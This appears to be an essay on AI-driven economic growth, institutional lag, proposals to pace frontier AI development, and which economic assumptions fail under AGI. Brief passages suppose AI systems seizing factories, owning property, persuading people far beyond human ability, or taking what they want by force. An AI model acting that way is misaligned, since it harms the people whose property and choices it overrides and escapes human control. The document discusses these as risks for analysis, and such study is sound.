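Institutions may find it harder to adapt to a small capability gap that develops in two years than to a very large one that develops over a century. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year and can decide all of them. Then AI that is no better than an ordinary lawyer makes preparing a case so cheap that the number filed doubles every year, while the court's capacity grows by 10% a year. After three years the court has about 10,400 undecided cases, nearly eight years' work at its new capacity. If the same eightfold increase in cases had taken 22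 years, the court would have kept up.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build it. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

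Events would have followed the same course in less time if everything had sped up equally, but people can't think or negotiate ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine technology changing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Laws and elections that run on fixed schedules would fall further behind if technology sped up. At ten times the usual pace, the two years between elections to the US House of Representatives would bring 20 years' worth of technological change, and a 20-year patent would last through 200 years' worth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

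Fast change can also break the kind of deal Salib and Goldstein hope for. In the table above, people can expect 40% from a war while the odds are even, but can get at most 21% from a deal once AI has a 99% chance of winning. If they expect the odds to change that much within a year, they may prefer to fight now, unless AI can bind itself to a more generous deal. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI a right to improve itself, partly because a sudden change in power would make the two sides' promises less credible.

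AI could also help institutions keep up, for example by sorting cases or drafting laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this help to matter, but some choices will come before good AI advisers exist. Others, such as agreeing to share power, are possible only while nobody knows who will end up ahead.

### Rules that slow the growth of the gap

Governments and companies could also slow AI development to give institutions more time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

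Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

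A waiting period would have little effect on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, which the project has revised several times. In this model, a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days. The delays are short because a company can continue its research during the wait with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

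A company that must wait 60 days before using a new model can continue its research with the old one. If the new model makes research 20% faster, those 60 days achieve as much as 50 days with the new model, so the wait delays the company by only ten days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 30 days. A waiting period is therefore more effective when each model is a large improvement on the last, and a company could weaken it by releasing many small improvements.

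Even a short wait could be useful if the company spends it testing a new model before it starts to influence its successors, but the wait gives legislatures and courts very little extra time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

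Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He would pause AI research now while governments tried to negotiate one.

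Any such agreement would need a way to check compliance. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. The Assembly presents this as a response to the speed of events, not as a replacement for legislation. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would need the same kind of checking. According to the employees' statement, the technical and political tools for pacing the whole industry do not yet exist.

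## Which economic assumptions carry over

Forecasts about AI and the economy combine premises of very different strength. Some belong to the logic of choice. Resources are limited, so electricity that runs a data centre can't also run a steelworks. Other premises are regularities that economists have observed in human economies, such as a labour force that grows by about one per cent a year. A third kind describes institutional conditions that most models assume without stating, such as that buyers and sellers can be counted.

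| Kind | Assumption | Why it holds now | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Using a resource for one purpose means giving up another | Energy, land, materials and time are finite | Nothing AI could plausibly do |
| Regularity | Labour grows slowly | A worker takes about 20 years to raise and train | Factories that turn out AI workers in months |
| Regularity | Capital doesn't think | Machines carry out their users' plans | AI that founds companies and does research |
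| Regularity | Rich economies grow at about 2% a year | New ideas depend on a limited number of researchers | Research labour that grows along with output |
| Regularity | Displaced workers find new work | Machines could not do the new jobs | AI that can do the new jobs too |
| Background | Buyers and sellers are separate and countable | Each person has one body and one mind | AIs that can copy themselves, merge or act as one |
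| Background | People are the final consumers | Only people spend money for their own ends | AI that owns property and has aims of its own |
| Background | Preferences are fairly stable | Persuasion has limited power over adults | AI that persuades far better than people do |

Scarcity is the safest of these assumptions. Even an AI more capable than any human organisation would have to choose how to use limited energy and land. But economic logic alone provides few numbers. Comparative advantage, for example, doesn't determine how much a person's work would earn. Forecasts of wages and growth take their numbers from empirical regularities, which economists measured in economies where no machine could do everything a worker does.

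An economic result can fail when its background assumptions change, even if the mathematics is correct. Suppose nine companies sell the same part, which costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 parts minus one for each dollar of the price. If each company chooses its output independently, a standard model of competition gives a price of $28. If copies of one AI run all nine companies and act as a single seller, the price is $60, though a regulator who counted nine companies would expect $28.

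Measured GDP also depends on who counts as a consumer. Suppose a power company sells $40 of electricity to an AI company, which sells $100 of services to the public. GDP is $100, because the electricity is a cost of production. If the AI instead earned $40 in wages and bought the same electricity for itself, GDP would be $140, although nobody had produced anything more.

Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it satisfies people's preferences, so it matters that those preferences are stable. An AI that could change them might leave people content with much less, and this would count as an improvement by the usual measure.

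### Byrnes on labour, capital and markets that never settle

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2025 that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes uses AGI to mean a future combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and robots that could do what ambitious adults do, including starting companies and learning new skills.

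Byrnes's first complaint is about the words "labour" and "capital". Companies would manufacture AGI as they do other capital, but it would learn, invent and make decisions as workers do. An economist who classes it as capital may picture something like an injection-moulding machine and overlook the possibility that AGI could found a rival company or seize the factory.

The second complaint concerns supply and demand. Byrnes (2025) had already set it out in January, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. When a population grows, people find new things to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. When demand for a manufactured product grows, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls. AGI would be both labour and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that its price stays high, while the second implies that its price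 becomes very low.

Byrnes resolves the conflict by expecting explosive growth. Companies rush to make more AGI if it is worth more than it costs, and entrepreneurs, including AGIs, rush to find new uses for it if it is cheap. Supply and demand therefore keep growing, possibly by far more than 100% a year. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because economists also have good historical reasons to think such growth absurd, but they can't rule it out and keep both principles.

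For example, suppose an AI worker costs $100,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself in two years. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls to about $10,700 after ten doublings.

| What happens to an AI worker's earnings | Earnings per year after ten doublings | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| They never fall | $50,000 | 11 weeks |
| They fall 3% per doubling, because land is scarce | $36,900 | 15 weeks |
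| They fall 21% per doubling, because machines and buildings are scarce too | $4,700 | 27 months |

In the top two rows, each generation of AI workers pays for the next one sooner than the generation before it did, so growth accelerates. In the bottom row, earnings fall slightly faster than costs, so investors' incentive to build more doesn't grow. Because of bottlenecks, the two principles produce an explosion only if AI can also expand the supply of most of the other inputs it works with.

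Byrnes claims that the market for AGI has no equilibrium, meaning that it has no normal level to return to after demand rises. In replies to readers, he compares AGI with socks. If demand for socks quadrupled, factories would catch up within months and the price would return to normal, whereas more AGI would keep creating new demand for AGI. Prices could still match supply with demand every day, and economists have long studied economies in which everything grows at a steady rate.

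Byrnes also complains that GDP growth is a poor measure of how much the world has changed, partly because a very useful technology may be very cheap. He adds that economics courses concentrate on trade that benefits both sides, although a much stronger party might gain more by taking what it wants. That danger depends on who can enforce property rights.

### What economists can answer

Economists can reply that Byrnes is criticising habits of thought rather than economic theory. According to Forethought, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of automation if automation goes far enough. It lists six papers from 2018 to 2024, including one by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Acemoglu's low growth forecast doesn't contradict that paper, because the forecast covers only tasks within reach of recent AI models.

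Other economists, such as Restrepo, have modelled AGI directly. Korinek and Suh find in *AGI Scenarios* that wages may fall further if growth is held back by resources that nobody can reproduce.

Ordinary supply and demand can also show which assumptions an extreme forecast needs. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht uses a basic growth model to ask what would reduce labour's share of income to zero rather than, say, from 60% to 30%. The share would fall to zero if, for example, machines could replace workers perfectly. Albrecht regards this outcome as a special case. Byrnes assumes nearly perfect replacement from the start, so much of their disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

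These answers show that economic theory can handle full automation, but they don't rebut Byrnes's complaint that most economists don't think about it when they make forecasts.

### Kulveit on ten unexamined assumptions

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, criticised economists' method in February 2026. An economic model reduces a complicated world to a few variables and equations. Kulveit thinks that choosing what to keep is the difficult part, and that readers pay too much attention to the mathematics that follows.

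In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, Trammell explains that some growth models, for simplicity, treat research as a function of spending on capital. Taken literally, these models imply that automating research would change nothing, because they leave out researchers. They also often assume that a company needs a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of an invention. If AI made inventions obsolete within weeks, companies might have less reason to invest in them, and growth could be slower than one would expect from the number of automated researchers.

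Kulveit illustrates the danger with a hypothetical forecast that depends on ten unexamined assumptions. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and any wrong one would reverse the conclusion. The chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. Slow growth in labour, stable preferences and secure property would be more likely to last if AI progress stalled. Suppose the world is equally likely to stay fairly normal or to change radically, and each assumption has a 90% chance of holding in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. Each assumption still has a 60% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 17%.

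| How the ten assumptions behave | Chance that the forecast stands |
|---|---|
| Independent, 60% each | 0.6% |
| Independent, 60% each, but only half of failures affect the conclusion | 11% |
| 60% each, more likely to hold in a normal world | 17% |
| Independent, 90% each | 35% |
| All hold or fail together, 60% | 60% |
| Two of them contradict each other | 0% |

The bottom row is a real possibility. Kulveit gives the example of an economist who treats AI as capital that anyone can buy and copy, but also expects people to keep their jobs because AI will be used for more valuable work. But an owner who can start another copy can use AI for both.

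A conclusion can hold even if some of the assumptions fail. If AIs became consumers, for instance, a forecast that human labour will earn a shrinking share of income could still be correct. The 0.6% is therefore a warning rather than an estimate of how often economists are right. Applying it to a particular forecast requires listing the assumptions and checking which of them would change the forecast if they failed.

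Kulveit recommends either including everything that could reverse the conclusion, such as politics and military power, or building a narrow model and stating clearly where it applies. The mistake is to present a narrow model as a forecast of the whole economy. Kulveit would ask any economist who models AGI whether the AIs are agents, what they consume, whether they own capital, and what kind of government the model assumes.

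### Hardware and software instead of capital and labour

One repair from within economics is to divide the inputs to production differently. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that making anything takes physical action and instructions. They call the two inputs hardware and software:

output = F(hardware, software)

Hardware includes human muscle, machines and computer chips. Software includes human thought, computer programs and AI. Each input is useless without the other, but within each one, machines can replace people.

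With this division, we don't have to decide whether AI is capital or labour. It also clarifies the common argument that new jobs have always replaced the ones machines destroyed. During the Industrial Revolution, machines replaced muscle and workers moved into jobs that required more thought. As Growiec and colleagues point out, that history doesn't show where workers would go if machines also did the thinking.

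Applied to the United States from 1968 to 2019, the framework gives growth of 3.5% a year for software and 1.8% for hardware. GDP grew by an average of 2.7% a year. Human cognitive work accounted for 42% of that growth, digital software for 28%, physical capital for 24% and physical labour for 6%.

The framework still has bottlenecks, and their strength depends on the elasticity of substitution. Growiec and colleagues use 0.83 between hardware and software. At that value, unlimited software with no extra hardware would raise output about 61-fold. At 0.6, the usual estimate for capital and labour, it would raise output only 3.4-fold. The researchers chose 0.83 to match a few averages, such as GDP growth and labour's share of income, so the data are little help in choosing between a 61-fold and a 3.4-fold gain.

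Growiec and colleagues expect AI to raise economic growth by an order of magnitude. People can copy software almost for free, so once AI can do all essential thinking, the amount of software would grow with the supply of chips. According to *The Hardware-Software Framework* (Growiec, 2025), the economy could eventually grow as fast as computing power, and people would find work only where they cost less than AI.

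That forecast goes well beyond the US data. From 1968 to 2019, the elasticity of substitution between human thought and digital software was only about 0.36, so neither could easily replace the other. The acceleration depends on AI removing that limit. The framework makes this assumption explicit but can't show that it will hold.

### Cunningham's calculation

*Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft essay by the economist Tom Cunningham, keeps the standard economic categories and counts AGI as labour. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical work through robots. It assumes that the United States starts with 100 million AGIs, about the number of high-end chips likely to exist worldwide in 2030, and that this number doubles every year.

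In a standard production function where labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a 59% increase. The draft gives a lower figure, one-third. Doubling the number of AGIs would have a smaller effect at first, because the country already has about 170 million human workers. Going from 100 million to 200 million AGIs would raise total labour by 37% and output by 23%. Capital would then grow with output, so Cunningham expects GDP eventually to double roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

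Cunningham considers the objection that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. At that rate, closing half of any fixed gap would take about 20 years.

| Year | Potential output (starting level = 1) | Actual output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3.5% |
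| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 21% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 56% |
| 7 | 128 | 9.4 | 85% |

In this calculation, even very slow adoption delays the boom by only about four years. But the calculation assumes that the number of AGIs keeps doubling regardless of actual output. By year seven, actual output is only 7% of potential output, and that smaller economy would have to pay for all the new chips and power stations.

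A more serious problem is that Cunningham counts chips, while the definition of AGI includes physical work. If robots multiplied more slowly than chips, physical work would remain a bottleneck. Cunningham answers objections about bottlenecks by saying that an economy that still needs humans for essential tasks doesn't yet have AGI. That follows from the definition, but AGI's arrival then depends on robot factories as well as algorithms.

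The essay also gives some support to Byrnes's complaint about habits. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected it to add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow AI progress. Cunningham finds such a small effect hard to understand. One explanation is that AI wouldn't surpass people at every task, and the remaining weak links could hold back growth for a long time. Another is that the experts didn't take the scenario literally.

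### Growth rates before the twentieth century

In recent history, rich countries have regularly grown by about 2% a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth, each more than 100 times as fast as the one before.

| Main source of growth | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous period |
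|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Possible next source | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 150 to 240 times (assumed) |

The range in the bottom row looks precise only because Hanson had so few past transitions to extrapolate from. Another model in the same paper, the sum of four growth curves, fits the data almost as well. It gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years and a next doubling time between 18 days and four years. In the abstract of another version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new period of much faster growth.

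World output has also not reached the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson attributed this to a slow transition that was still under way, and he expected the world to pass its midpoint in about 2020. According to Growiec and colleagues, world output still takes 20 to 30 years to double.

Growth may instead have accelerated smoothly. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online debate, David Roodman describes a model in which the growth rate depends on the level of output *y*:

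growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant. Growth is steady if *B* is zero, but any value above zero makes output infinite by a fixed date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The model fits the Industrial Revolution rather badly, giving only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in bursts and that, because the data are so poor, sophisticated statistics may add little to an ordinary argument.

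Both accounts suggest that growth rates can change greatly. Neither shows whether AI will cause the next change, because no earlier acceleration came from machines that do research. Economists also have reason to be cautious about applying recent models to much faster growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, the more sceptical side notes that ten years of 20% growth would produce roughly 90 years' worth of ordinary progress, and doubts that growth models are reliable so far outside experience. That doubt applies to forecasts of 2% growth after AGI as much as to forecasts of 20%.

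### What forecasting records can test

Recent forecasts test the habit of expecting change to stay slow more directly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from roughly the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

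| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
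| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Not yet | Not yet |

Todd's forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd gave substantial weight to a return to the earlier trend. Expecting a return to normal works well for most economic statistics, so this error is some evidence for Byrnes's view that experience with ordinary economies can mislead.

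Other forecasting records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

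The final row of the table, the most relevant to economics, shows that forecasters who badly underestimated AI were still right that GDP and employment would not change much by now. This result fits the evidence that the tasks left to humans limit the gains from partial automation, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the work. Todd scored AI's abilities, its use and the revenue of the companies that sell it, so the results don't test whether courts, property rights or firms would keep working as they do now.
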